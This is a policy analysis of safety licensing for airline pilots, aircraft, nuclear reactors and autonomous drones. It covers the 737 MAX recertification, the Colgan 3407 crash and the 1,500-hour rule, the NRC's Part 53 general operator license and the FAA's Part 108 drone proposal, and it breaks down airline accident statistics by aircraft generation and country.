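Countries can also lose confidence in a regulator with a much stronger reputation. EASA approved the 737 MAX in 2017, relying heavily on the FAA's work. After the Ethiopian crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did, Britain and the EU one day before, and Canada a few hours before. The European ban also applied to visiting aircraft, including those from countries that still considered the MAX safe to fly. Those aircraft had valid airworthiness certificates, which Article 33 normally obliges other countries to recognize.

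The FAA lifted its grounding of the 737 MAX in November 2020, and EASA took another ten weeks to finish its own review. EASA made its own test flights and examined flight controls beyond MCAS. It also let pilots pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stall warning, which the FAA's procedures did not include. At EASA's urging, Boeing agreed to develop a further check on the angle-of-attack readings, which became part of the improved system on the MAX 10. China did not clear the design until December 2021.

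Trade tensions with the United States may have affected China's timing, so its delay is weaker evidence of a technical disagreement. Europe's review is stronger evidence, because EASA chose to repeat some of the FAA's work despite a long-standing agreement between them. Few other regulators have the engineers to do this, so most must still decide whose approval to trust.

### Why reactor licenses stop at the border

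Nuclear power has no equivalent of Article 33. A reactor stays in one country, so no other country has to decide whether to let it in. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 requires each member to run its own licensing system. Members review each other's safety reports but need not accept each other's licenses. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends experts to assess a national regulator at the government's invitation. A country that distrusts its neighbor's regulator can't respond as Europe did to PIA, even though radiation from an accident could cross the border.

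A company that sells one reactor design in several countries must therefore go through several full reviews. Regulators have tried to share some of the work. In 2009, for example, the British, Finnish and French regulators jointly asked for changes to the control systems of the EPR, a large French-designed reactor, because they were concerned that its safety systems were not independent enough of the systems that ran the plant day to day. Each regulator still made its own licensing decision.

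The NRC and its Canadian counterpart agreed in 2019 to cooperate on reviews of advanced reactors, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation joined them in 2024. The British and American governments went further in September 2025 with the Atlantic Partnership for Advanced Nuclear Energy, which lets each country's regulator use the other's assessment of a design in its own review. The governments aim to complete design reviews within two years and site licensing within one. Each country still issues its own license.

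Sharing reviews makes sense when two regulators would otherwise check the same routine calculations. But the second regulator can also inherit the first one's mistakes, as EASA did when it approved the MAX. At San Onofre, Mitsubishi's steam-flow figures looked acceptable until NRC inspectors ran a different computer program. A second regulator would improve safety more by independently repeating a few critical calculations than by rereading the first one's entire report.

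## Colgan Air 3407 and the 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots

On the night of February 12, 2009, a regional airliner stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one person on the ground. Congress responded by requiring airline first officers (copilots) to hold the same certificate as captains. Earning that certificate normally takes 1,500 hours of flying, and both pilots of the Buffalo flight already had more than that.

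After the Colgan Air 3407 crash, Congress made airline pilot licenses harder to get. Governments had doubted whether pilots in Pakistan had really earned their licenses, but nobody had that doubt in this case. The 1,500-hour rule is about as close as either industry comes to a test of tightening only the licensing of people, because Congress wrote the number into law and it took effect on a fixed date.

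### A stall on the approach to Buffalo

Colgan Air was flying a Bombardier Q400 turboprop from Newark as Continental Connection Flight 3407. As the crew slowed to land, neither pilot noticed that the speed had fallen too far. At 131 knots the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, went off. The wing had not stalled yet. A switch for icy conditions made the warning come at a higher speed than usual, and the pilots did not take this into account.

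The correct response was to lower the nose and add power. The captain added power but pulled the nose up, which stalled the wing. Another device then pushed the controls forward to lower the nose, but he pulled against it. The first officer retracted the flaps, contrary to the company's procedure for a stall. The aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute after the first warning.

The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) gives the captain's response to a stall warning as the probable cause. The contributing factors included the crew's failure to monitor the airspeed, their chatting when the rules forbade it, and Colgan's inadequate procedures for choosing approach speeds in icing conditions. The ice had little effect on the aircraft.

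The report's conclusions, reprinted in NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022), cover people, organizations and machines. They describe both pilots as "properly certificated and qualified", but airline training had not fully prepared them for an unexpected stall. The Q400's speed display lacked features that would have made the falling speed easier to notice. FAA oversight standards did not ensure that fast-growing airlines handled their growth safely.

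Both pilots were probably tired, too. The first officer had traveled overnight from Seattle on two cargo flights, and a colleague saw the captain asleep in the crew room that morning. The NTSB could not determine how much fatigue affected them, and its board members disagreed about whether to call it a contributing factor, according to AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot’s Actions Caused Colgan Crash*.

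### The pilots' hours

| | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours when Colgan hired them | 618 | 1,470 |
| Flight hours at the time of the crash | 3,379 | 2,244 |
| Certificate | Airline transport pilot, since October 2007 | Commercial pilot |

The captain therefore had more than twice the hours that Congress later required, and he already held an airline transport pilot certificate. The first officer had enough hours to take the tests for that certificate, but she would still have had to pass them. In its 46 findings, the NTSB did not blame the crash on too few total flight hours.

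Under the rule, the captain would have needed another 882 flight hours before joining Colgan, and the first officer another 30. Supporters of the rule can reasonably point out that the NTSB traced the captain's weak instrument flying to early in his career. But 30 more hours of instructing in Arizona would hardly have changed the first officer's inexperience with bad weather. Only six of her 1,470 hours had involved flying by instruments in real weather, and she told the captain during the flight that she had never seen icing conditions before joining Colgan.

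The captain's test record was a better warning of his weaknesses than his flight hours. He failed four FAA flight tests between 1991 and 2007, and passed each on a later attempt. Three of the failures came before he applied to Colgan, but he mentioned only one on his application. He also failed a Colgan proficiency check in 2006. Nobody put these results together. Colgan's records lacked the detail to show the pattern, and the airline did not use every available source to check his background.

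### What Congress and the FAA required

Before the crash, a first officer on most domestic airline flights needed only a commercial pilot certificate, which takes about 250 hours of flight time. The Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010 required every pilot at an airline operating under Part 121 to hold an airline transport pilot certificate by August 2013, even if the FAA failed to write a rule. It set the minimum for that certificate at 1,500 hours, the same as in existing FAA rules.

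The law let the FAA credit academic courses toward the 1,500 hours, but only if they would do more for safety than the missing flight time. In its July 2013 rule, FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013), the agency used this power to create a restricted certificate, which lets a pilot work as a first officer but not as a captain. The *2015 Pilot Source Study*, part of a series of studies of newly hired pilots, summarizes the reduced minimums:

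- 750 hours for pilots trained by the US military
- 1,000 hours for graduates of an approved bachelor's program with 60 credit hours of approved courses
- 1,250 hours for graduates of an approved bachelor's or associate's program with 30 such credit hours

An advisory committee of aviation experts had wanted the FAA to give extra weight to flying that resembled airline work. The agency replied that such a system would be too complicated, and that the law allowed credit for courses but not for better kinds of flight experience. The certificate does require some cross-country, night and instrument flying. Beyond those minimums, an hour spent circling a small airport in good weather counts as much as an hour spent flying through a winter storm.

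The rule also added requirements besides total hours. Applicants for the certificate must take a course with 30 hours of classroom work and 10 hours in simulators, covering subjects such as stalls, icing and working as a crew. First officers need a type rating, which shows that they can fly the particular model of aircraft. New captains need 1,000 hours of airline or similar experience, which the Colgan captain would easily have had.

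### The FAA's estimate of the benefit

The FAA estimated that requiring first officers to hold an airline transport pilot certificate would cost about $6.4 billion, and that academic credits would reduce this by $2.3 billion. It listed the benefits of this requirement as "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". It expected the new course and type rating to cost $313 million and produce $577 million in benefits.

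FAA accident investigators had reviewed crashes in which the first officer had fewer than 1,500 hours, and found no connection between the crashes and the first officer's lack of the certificate. They attributed the crashes to problems that the course and type rating would address. Even when the FAA attributed the prevention of such accidents entirely to the certificate requirement, it valued the benefit at only $16 million.

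This kind of analysis can miss a lot. An accident report may not reveal that a more experienced first officer would have spoken up a few seconds earlier. But the benefit would have to be hundreds of times the FAA's highest estimate to cover the cost, so the requirement would fail a cost-benefit test even if that estimate were modestly too low.

### What else changed

The same law ordered several other changes, most of which made airlines responsible for their pilots' fitness and training.

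| Change | When it took effect |
|---|---|
| New limits on duty hours, and longer rest, for passenger airline pilots | January 2014 |
| Airline training in recovering from stalls | Rule issued November 2013; airlines had until March 2019 |
| Safety management systems, which airlines use to find and reduce hazards | Rule issued January 2015; airlines had until March 2018 |
| A national database of pilots' test failures and employment records | Rule issued 2021; fully replaced the old system in September 2024 |

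The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), the rule on stall training, also required airlines to give remedial training to pilots who perform poorly. These changes match the NTSB's findings much more closely than the hour requirement does. They also make it harder to tell what the hour requirement achieved, because some of them began within months of it.

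### The accident record before and after

Crashes of regional airliners at Charlotte, Kirksville and Lexington killed 83 people between 2003 and 2006. After the Colgan crash, accidents at Part 121 airlines killed only two passengers until January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

That is a remarkable improvement, but it began too early for the rule to explain all of it. For more than four of those years, until August 2013, airlines could still hire first officers with a few hundred hours, although hiring was slow and so few beginners were joining. Inexperienced pilots also did not cause most of the earlier crashes. The two pilots who tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, for example, each had more than 4,500 hours.

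In February 2019 an Atlas Air cargo jet crashed in Texas, killing all three people aboard, after the first officer wrongly sensed that the aircraft was stalling and pushed the nose down. Like the Colgan captain, he had failed several tests and had concealed parts of his training history from his employer. In 2020 the NTSB named the FAA's slow work on the pilot records database, which Congress had ordered in 2010, as a contributing factor. The hour requirement had been in force for more than five years at the time of the crash, and the first officer, with about 5,000 hours, far exceeded it.

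### Do pilots with more hours train better?

Because fatal crashes are rare, researchers have studied how new first officers perform in airline training. The results give the rule little support. According to the FAA's 2013 summary of the early Pilot Source Studies, pilots with 500 to 1,000 hours did best in the 2010 study, and those with 1,001 to 1,500 hours were the most likely to complete training in the 2012 study. A journal article on the 2012 results concluded that flight hours were a poor predictor of performance.

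The 2015 study compared pilots hired before and after the rule. The Pilot Supply Summit, the group of airlines and educators that requested the study, announced that failures to complete initial training increased by 9.87 percent among pilots hired after the rule. Pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours completed training more often and needed less extra instruction. Those with more than 4,500 hours failed to complete it more often.

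One explanation is that skills fade. New pilots now wait between earning their commercial certificate and starting at an airline, and many spend that time instructing beginners in small aircraft. At the 500 hours a year that the FAA assumed, getting from 250 hours to 1,500 takes two and a half years. *Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Smith et al., 2017) concluded that this wait had reduced the benefits of pilots' earlier education and experience.

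These differences may have causes other than flight hours, however. Since 2013, a pilot can join an airline with fewer than 1,500 hours only after military training or an approved university program, so the better results may reflect the training or the selection of students. Better-paying airlines may have passed over an applicant who comes to a regional airline with 4,500 hours. The rise in failures may also partly reflect a smaller pool of applicants, which the FAA had predicted would hurt low-paying airlines.

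Training results are also only an indirect measure of safety. A pilot just out of flight school may learn a new aircraft quickly and still have poor judgment in bad weather. The studies suggest that total hours are a crude way to pick good trainees, but they can't show how many hours a first officer needs to be safe.

### Europe's lower requirement

European airlines can hire first officers with about 200 flight hours, usually after a structured course that prepares them for airline work. European captains need 1,500 hours, as American captains already did before the Colgan crash.

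Europe's record since 2009 gives little sign that the lower requirement is dangerous. Its worst crash of that period was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic less than four months after the Colgan accident, killing 228 people. The copilot at the controls had about 2,900 flight hours, well over 1,500, but he pulled the nose up and kept the aircraft in a stall, much as the Colgan captain had. In March 2015, a Germanwings first officer with only a few hundred hours crashed his aircraft deliberately, which more flight experience would not have prevented. After that crash, no passenger airline based in the European Union lost a large airliner in a fatal crash through 2024.

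This is decent evidence that low-hour first officers can be safe, given the right training and a captain with much more experience. It is weaker evidence that the United States could simply drop its minimum, because European flight schools and airlines have built their selection and training around beginners. Crashes are so rare in both places that the records might not show a real difference in safety between the two systems.

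### The unions and families against the regional airlines

The families of the Colgan victims campaigned for the law and have defended it since. In comments on the FAA's proposal, they asked for 1,500 hours of actual flying from every pilot, with no credit for coursework. The American Airlines pilots' union told the FAA that there was no substitute for experience and that classrooms and simulators could not properly teach some of the skills pilots gain by flying. A coalition of pilots' unions objected that credit for coursework would let wealthier students "purchase" their qualifications through expensive universities.

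The largest pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), goes further, calling the 2010 act "the most effective aviation safety law of this century" in its *Fact vs. Myth*. That may well be true of the law as a whole, but ALPA credits the 1,500 hours in particular, and the drop in deaths doesn't show how much the hours contributed compared with the stall training or the rest rules.

Airlines and manufacturers countered that flight time alone is a poor measure of a pilot's skill. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association wanted no minimum and more attention to training quality. In 2016 the Aviation Accreditation Board International, which accredits university flight programs, used the latest Pilot Source Study to call for new routes into airline jobs, according to AviationPros' *New Independent Population Study by Aviation Accreditation Board International* (2016). Universities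 with flight programs would gain from such routes, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

Both sides also have money at stake. A higher minimum limits the supply of pilots, which helps unions bargain for pay, while regional airlines need new pilots to replace those who leave for larger airlines. AVweb's *Regionals, ALPA Face Off Over Pilot Shortage* reports that the regional airlines told a House hearing they had cut flights by 25 percent because major airlines were taking their pilots. ALPA answered that there was no shortage, only a training backlog after the pandemic. Eno Center for Transportation's *GAO Catalogs Aviation Workforce Woes* reports that ALPA also blamed the airlines for shrinking their workforces in 2020.

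The available figures suggest that the supply of pilots has grown rather than shrunk. GAO's *Aviation Workforce* (2023) found that the number of people qualified to fly for US passenger airlines grew from 2017 through 2022, though GAO could not determine whether supply would keep up with demand. A later GAO review found that pilot certifications grew about 10 percent between 2017 and 2024, mostly from 2021 onward. Regional airlines raised average pay for first-year first officers from about $52 an hour in 2021 to about $93 in 2024.

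Better pay might improve safety, a possibility both sides overlook when they argue about hours. The Colgan first officer had earned $15,800 before tax in the previous year, lived with her parents near Seattle, and planned to rest on a crew-room couch before her flight. It is unclear how much the 1,500-hour rule contributed to the later rise in pilot pay, because the rise came eight years after the rule, during a hiring boom.

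### Where the rule stands in 2026

The FAA has resisted pressure to loosen the rule. In 2022 it refused to let Republic Airways, a regional airline, hire graduates of its own training program with 750 hours. Some members of Congress wanted to count more simulator time toward the 1,500 hours, but Congress left the minimum unchanged when it renewed the FAA's authority in 2024.

That law did order an Enhanced Qualification Program, in which airlines would give extra training to pilots seeking the restricted certificate. The FAA has been slow to set it up. GAO recommended that the agency publish a timeline for issuing the program's requirements, according to HSToday's *FAA Could Strengthen Regional Pilot Pipeline by Establishing Timelines for Training Initiatives*. The 1,500-hour rule was still in force in July 2026, when *What Is The 1500-Hour Rule For Pilots?* (Cowley, 2026) described it as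 strict but very effective.

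## New rules that drop the individual license for some reactors and drones

After the Colgan crash, Congress made it harder to qualify as an airline pilot. Two US regulators are now loosening individual licensing requirements for machines that largely run themselves. The NRC's Part 53, in force since April 29, 2026, allows some new reactors to run without operators the agency has individually examined. In August 2025 the FAA proposed letting companies fly drones beyond the operator's sight without a licensed pilot. Both regulators are moving duties from a licensed person to the machine and the company that runs it.

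Part 53 is optional, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* explains. Companies can still license a new reactor under the older rules, and operators at existing plants keep their individual licenses.

### Reactors that do not depend on their operators

Part 53 divides plants into two classes. If the plan for handling an accident relies on people, the plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", and its operators need individual licenses. If the plan works with nobody doing anything, the plant is a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". The NRC decides which class a plant belongs to when it approves the operating or combined license. Under eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, a self-reliant design must meet five criteria:

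1. The plant stays within the NRC's safety limits without anyone acting to control an accident.
2. A systematic analysis of the plant's risks confirms this for the whole range of events that the designers must consider.
3. When the designers divide the plant's tasks between people and equipment, no safety function depends on a person.
4. No believable human error can disable the safety features, and nobody has to operate them by hand if equipment fails.
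5. The backup layers of protection require no important human action.

The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island, which the operators turned down, would have failed the fourth criterion.

In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) explained that the test is whether safety relies on the operator, so being highly automated is not enough for a plant to qualify. One commenter wanted the fourth criterion to name digital software and controls as an acceptable way to meet it. The NRC declined because it wanted very robust protection against human error, such as a reactor's ability to shed heat naturally. Elsewhere in the replies it left applicants free to use automation, so software isn't ruled out.

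The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed that a plant should qualify if it could go 72 hours without human help, and warned that few designs could meet a requirement with no time limit. The NRC rejected the proposal because a fixed number of hours would not show that the plant had reached a safe final state. It did relax the fifth criterion, whose proposed wording could have required every backup layer to work without people. Another commenter had called that excessive and probably impractical.

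### A license that nobody applies for

The NRC could not simply abolish the operator's license at these plants, because the Atomic Energy Act requires it to license the individuals who work a reactor's controls. When one commenter suggested accepting the utility's own certification of its operators, the NRC replied that the law would not allow this because the agency must set uniform conditions for licensing operators.

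The NRC's solution is a general license, which the regulation itself grants to everyone who meets its conditions, without an application or a license letter. Under eCFR's *§ 53.810 Generally licensed reactor operators*, it covers anyone whose job at a self-reliant plant may involve working the controls.

| | Existing plants (Part 55) | Individually licensed under Part 53 | Generally licensed under Part 53 |
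|---|---|---|---|
| Application to the NRC | Yes | Yes | No |
| First examination | NRC approves it and gives the operating test | NRC approves it; the utility may give and grade it | Utility writes, gives and grades it under an NRC-approved program |
| NRC medical requirements | Yes | Yes | No, but drug, alcohol and fitness-for-duty rules apply |
| Length of license | Six years, or until the job ends | Six years, or until the job ends | Until the job ends |

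The middle column shows that Part 53 also gives utilities more control over examinations at plants that do depend on their operators.

The NRC can still suspend the general license for one person, for example for a willful violation or for conduct that endangers the plant. The operator must also report a felony conviction within 30 days. As under the deliberate misconduct rule, a person may work until the agency forbids it. But the NRC may know little about the people it could suspend, because the utility sends it a list of their names once a year and does not have to report departures in between.

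### What the utility and its operators must still do

The utility takes over most of the job of deciding who is competent. It must train the operators, much as existing plants do, and examine them at the start and periodically afterward. eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* requires the NRC to approve the training and examination programs before the utility uses them. The utility must also give the NRC the chance to attend each examination, though the NRC doesn't approve each one. Anyone who fails a later examination must stop operating the reactor until they have retrained and passed. The utility must keep each operator's examination answers for as long as that person works at the plant.

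It must also make sure the design still meets the five criteria. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to delete this duty because Part 53 already has a rule on plant changes, similar to the one Edison used at San Onofre. The NRC kept the duty because the rule on changes only determines whether a given change needs a license amendment. Without the duty, a utility could make several small changes that each needed no amendment but together made the plant dependent on its operators again.

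Operators must still monitor a fueled reactor at all times. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 53.805*, a copy of the regulation, they must be able to judge whether equipment is fit for use, evaluate emergency conditions, send staff to handle problems, carry out their part of the emergency plan, and notify the authorities. They must also be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are working. The NRC originally required the design to allow this only at self-reliant plants, but extended the requirement to both classes of plant after a commenter pointed out the gap.

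Both classes of plant must also have an engineer available to the operators for situations their training and procedures don't cover. Under the version of the rule on CustomsMobile, the engineer must know the plant and have either a suitable degree or a state license as a Professional Engineer. The engineer can be off-site. This requirement suggests that the NRC does not expect any safety analysis to foresee everything.

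### Objections to the general license

One commenter wanted these operators to have the same kind of license as other reactor operators, with similar medical checks. The NRC replied that these operators do hold a license, and that they need less oversight because they have little effect on safety at a self-reliant plant. The first point is legally correct, but the commenter wanted the government to check each person, which it doesn't do under a general license.

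Michael Keller, of the company Hybrid Power Technologies, was more concerned about who would be in charge. He argued that nuclear plants are exceptionally hard to manage and that the causes of early accidents reflected this. He wanted one manager on each shift to have authority over everyone operating the plant and to know about every activity involving it. The manager would need a site certificate and periodic training, and the NRC could object to the choice, but Keller did not want extensive federal requirements beyond that. The NRC rejected the idea as "overly restrictive" for a rule that has to suit many kinds of reactor. A self-reliant plant must still describe how it will keep someone responsible for operations at all times, but it need not give one person all the authority Keller proposed.

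A third objection concerned the evidence that a plant can do without its operators. Romney Duffey, who commented as an individual, asked how the NRC would decide how much redundancy was enough when risk assessments have limited capabilities and leave out some accident scenarios. The NRC answered that it would judge each design separately. That may be unavoidable with so many types of reactor, but it doesn't address the missing scenarios, which were also a flaw in the NRC's risk estimate for Davis-Besse.

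Other commenters thought the NRC had kept too many requirements. One called the simulator rules overly burdensome for operators who have no safety function. The Nuclear Energy Institute doubted that the general license would reduce paperwork enough to be worthwhile. The NRC said utilities would avoid applications, renewals and medical examinations, and estimated savings of about $2 million per plant. That is a small part of the cost of a large reactor but could matter for a very small one. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an analysis from a research group that supports nuclear power, calls the new category a significant improvement because staffing rules written for large plants can raise the cost of small or autonomous ones.

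The case for the general license is strong if the safety analysis is right. An examination can't prevent many accidents at a plant where operator error can't cause one and no operator action is needed to stop one. If the analysis is wrong, the operators may have to handle an accident that nobody planned for, and the utility will have tested them for a plant that was supposed to be safe without their help. A conventional license would help only if its examination covered that accident, and the examinations before Three Mile Island didn't cover the one that happened there.

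### Drones that fly beyond the operator's sight

The FAA's current rules for small commercial drones, Part 107, require a person flying one to pass a knowledge test and hold a remote pilot certificate, or to work under the direct supervision of someone who has done so. Someone must normally keep the drone in sight. A company that wants to fly drones out of sight needs special permission, which is impractical for a delivery service with many drones.

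The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make flights beyond the operator's line of sight routine below 400 feet for drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects the rule to transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and deliveries.

The company would need one of two approvals. An operating permit would cover lower-risk work and limit the size and number of drones. A delivery company with a permit, for example, could have up to 100 drones in service, each weighing no more than 55 pounds with its cargo. An operating certificate would allow larger or riskier operations under closer FAA oversight, and the company would need a safety management system like those airlines must have.

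Under the proposal, every company would have to name an operations supervisor who is accountable for the safety and security of the whole operation, much as Keller wanted for reactors. Flight coordinators would watch the flights and step in if necessary, and one coordinator could oversee several drones. Neither supervisors nor coordinators would need a pilot certificate or have to pass an FAA test. The government would run security checks on them, but the company would train them and would alone decide whether they were competent.

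The FAA reasons that traditional piloting skills would matter much less because these drones fly themselves. A coordinator would give simple instructions, such as telling a drone to land, and would not steer it by hand.

The drone would not need a type certificate or an airworthiness certificate. Its manufacturer would test the design and submit a declaration that it meets industry standards the FAA has accepted. The FAA would have to accept the declaration before anyone could use the drone under Part 108, but it would not make its own detailed findings on the design as it does for an airliner. The FAA has used a similar system since 2004 for light-sport aircraft, which are mostly small recreational planes. Although the proposal drops the individual license, it adds a new one for companies that provide automated services to keep drones apart, which the FAA would certify.

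The FAA's Part 108 rule was not yet final in early December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported on December 3, in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that it had been under White House review since July 10. Congress had given the FAA until December 7 to issue it.

The most contested part of the proposal concerns collisions. Pilots are supposed to look out for other aircraft, and a drone needs some other way to detect them. An aircraft with people aboard would sometimes have to give way to a drone if the aircraft was not electronically broadcasting its position. The proposal makes exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The rule would shift part of the duty to avoid collisions from the drone's operator to the pilots of other aircraft, who may find a small drone very hard to see. The FAA reopened public comments on this part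 in January 2026. According to Ryan, GAO later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

### How good the evidence is

Both regulators are relying on evidence that the machine is safe without a skilled person at the controls. The NRC reviews a reactor's safety analysis itself before it licenses the plant. The FAA would depend more on the drone manufacturer's own declaration, which is a weaker check. Boeing failed to tell the FAA about its 10-second simulator test, even though the FAA was also reviewing the aircraft, which shows what a regulator can miss when it depends on a manufacturer.

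But it is much easier to learn from experience with drones than with reactors. A company can fly thousands of trips and record every failure, and most failures of a small drone will not kill anyone. A new type of reactor has little operating history, and no one can put it through a severe accident to test it, so the NRC has to rely mainly on calculations and on tests of individual parts. The NRC's stricter review is reasonable given how much harm a reactor accident could do.

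Flight experience is less useful for judging the risk of the worst drone accident, a collision with an aircraft carrying people. Such collisions should be rare, so even a long run of safe flights might not show that the risk is low enough. The FAA therefore needs direct tests of whether drones can detect and avoid other aircraft, including those that do not broadcast their position.

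## What accident records show about which layer improved safety

Commercial airlines have a long safety record, which new reactors and delivery drones lack. Between 1968 and 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a flight worldwide. Between 2018 and 2022, it was one in 13.7 million, about 39 times safer. Aircraft, training, airlines and regulators all changed in between, so we can't tell from these figures alone which layer of licensing made flying safer. Researchers have learned more by comparing aircraft designs, countries, airlines and reactor owners, though each of these comparisons has a serious weakness.

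### How much safer flying and reactors have become

The figures come from Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor who has studied airline safety for decades. He prefers to count deaths per boarding, because that gives the chance that someone holding a boarding pass will die on the trip. MIT News' *Study: Flying Keeps Getting Safer* lists his results:

| Years | Risk of death per boarding, worldwide | Times safer than the period before |
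|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 |

American airlines improved even faster. In the late 1990s the FAA set a goal of cutting the fatality rate on scheduled passenger flights 80 percent by 2007. Barnett (2019) calculated that the risk of death per flight fell by 95 percent, from 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–1996 to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–2015.

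The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights worldwide in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The year 2025 was worse than average, with 394 deaths on board, but 241 of them were in the crash of Air India Flight 171.

Reactors have improved too, judging by events less serious than accidents. In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly several times a year, while many now go a full year without doing so. The NRC figures behind the recent inspection cuts show about 60 percent fewer events that could have led to core damage in 2024 than in 2000. Utilities' estimates of the risk of core damage have also fallen since the early 1990s, but better modeling can lower an estimate without any change to the plant.

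### What newer aircraft contributed

Airbus sorts airliners into four generations by their technology. The first two, from the 1950s and 1960s, have almost disappeared from service. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) compares the two that remain:

| | Generation 3 (from 1980) | Generation 4 (from 1988) |
|---|---|---|
| Main advance | Electronic displays, computerized navigation, terrain warnings | Fly-by-wire controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits |
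| Share of flights in 2025 | 41% | 59% |
| Fatal accidents per million flights, 2016–2025 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Aircraft destroyed or beyond economic repair, per million flights | 0.44 | 0.10 |

Both generations flew in the same decade, so general improvements in air traffic control or weather forecasting can't explain the gap. A plausible cause is the fly-by-wire system in generation 4 aircraft, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and can block a command that would stall the wing. Fatal accidents from loss of control are 91 percent rarer in generation 4 than in generation 3, according to Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, and generation 4 had none in the last decade. But the protection can fail. Air France Flight 447, a generation 4 aircraft, lost its stall protection when ice blocked its speed sensors.

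Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79 percent of generation 4 flights in 2025. It puts the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3, so the two MAX crashes count against the older group. It also leaves out the Air India crash of a generation 4 Boeing 787, because investigators have not settled the cause. Including that crash would raise the generation 4 rate by only about 0.005.

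A bigger problem is that airlines with newer aircraft may also have more money and better training. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2016* (2017) puts Generation 2's lowest sustained rate at around 0.7 fatal accidents per million flights. In the ten years to 2016, as airlines retired all but 468 of the aircraft, the rate was 1.86. The designs were the same, but the aircraft were older and had probably passed to airlines with less money to maintain them. The later rate is based on few flights, but it suggests that a generation's accident rate depends partly on which airlines fly it.

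### Splitting the fall between newer aircraft and everything else

Airbus's figures allow a rough estimate of how much newer aircraft contributed to the recent fall in fatal accidents. The starting rates, from Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2015*, cover the ten years to 2015. The later rates cover the ten years to 2025, so the two periods don't overlap.

| | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Average, weighted by flights |
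|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flights in 2015 | 0.9% | 53.6% | 45.5% | |
| Fatal accidents per million flights to 2015 | 1.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.168 |
| Share of flights in 2025 | About 0 | 41% | 59% | |
| Fatal accidents per million flights to 2025 | | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.081 |

The weighted average fell by 0.087. If airlines had switched to the 2025 mix of aircraft but each generation had stayed as dangerous as it was in 2015, the average would have been 0.41 × 0.20 + 0.59 × 0.10, or 0.141. The change of aircraft therefore accounts for 0.168 − 0.141 = 0.027, or 31 percent of the fall. The other 69 percent came from each generation becoming safer.

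That split depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Newer aircraft | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 31% | 69% |
| Leave out generation 2 | 18% | 82% |
| Count destroyed aircraft instead of fatal accidents | 38% | 62% |
| Start from the ten years to 2017 | 39% | 61% |
| Half the gap between generations is due to the airlines that fly them | 15% | 85% |
| Half the improvement within each generation is due to better equipment | 65% | 35% |

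Generation 2 aircraft made under 1 percent of flights in 2015, but retiring them accounts for about half of the contribution from newer aircraft. The fourth row uses figures from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2017*, which overlap with the latest figures by two years. Rounding in the published rates could also change the first result by about three percentage points either way.

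The last two assumptions matter most. Nobody has measured either, but both are probably true to some extent. Manufacturers keep adding new models and safety equipment within a generation, so some of the improvement that the calculation assigns to "everything else" comes from better machines. A fair conclusion is that better machines contributed substantially to the last decade's improvement, accounting for somewhere between a sixth and two-thirds of it. "Everything else" also covers much more than the licensing of people and companies, including airports, air traffic control and weather forecasting.

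### The same aircraft in different countries

Airbus and Boeing sell the same models worldwide, so large differences in safety between countries suggest a cause other than aircraft design. Barnett estimates the chance that someone who picks a flight at random will die on it, weighting each crash by the proportion of passengers killed. *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records* (Barnett, 2010) covers 2000 to 2007, and *Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2019) covers the following decade.

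| Group of countries | Risk of death per flight, 2000–2007 | Risk of death per flight, 2008–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional first world | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 21.6 million |
| Newly industrialized or recently rich | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 7.5 million |
| Other developing countries | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 800,000 |

In 2008–2017, the poorest group was about 27 times as dangerous as the richest, and it had not improved since the previous period. But a country can move up quickly. China was in the middle group in 2000–2007, and its risk in 2008–2017 was 1 in 65.2 million per flight. Eastern Europe had no passenger deaths in that decade, and Barnett moved both into the safest group.

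According to MIT News, the middle group of countries had caught up with the safest group by 2018–2022, with about one death per 80 million boardings in each. The risk in the remaining countries was 36.5 times that in the safest group.

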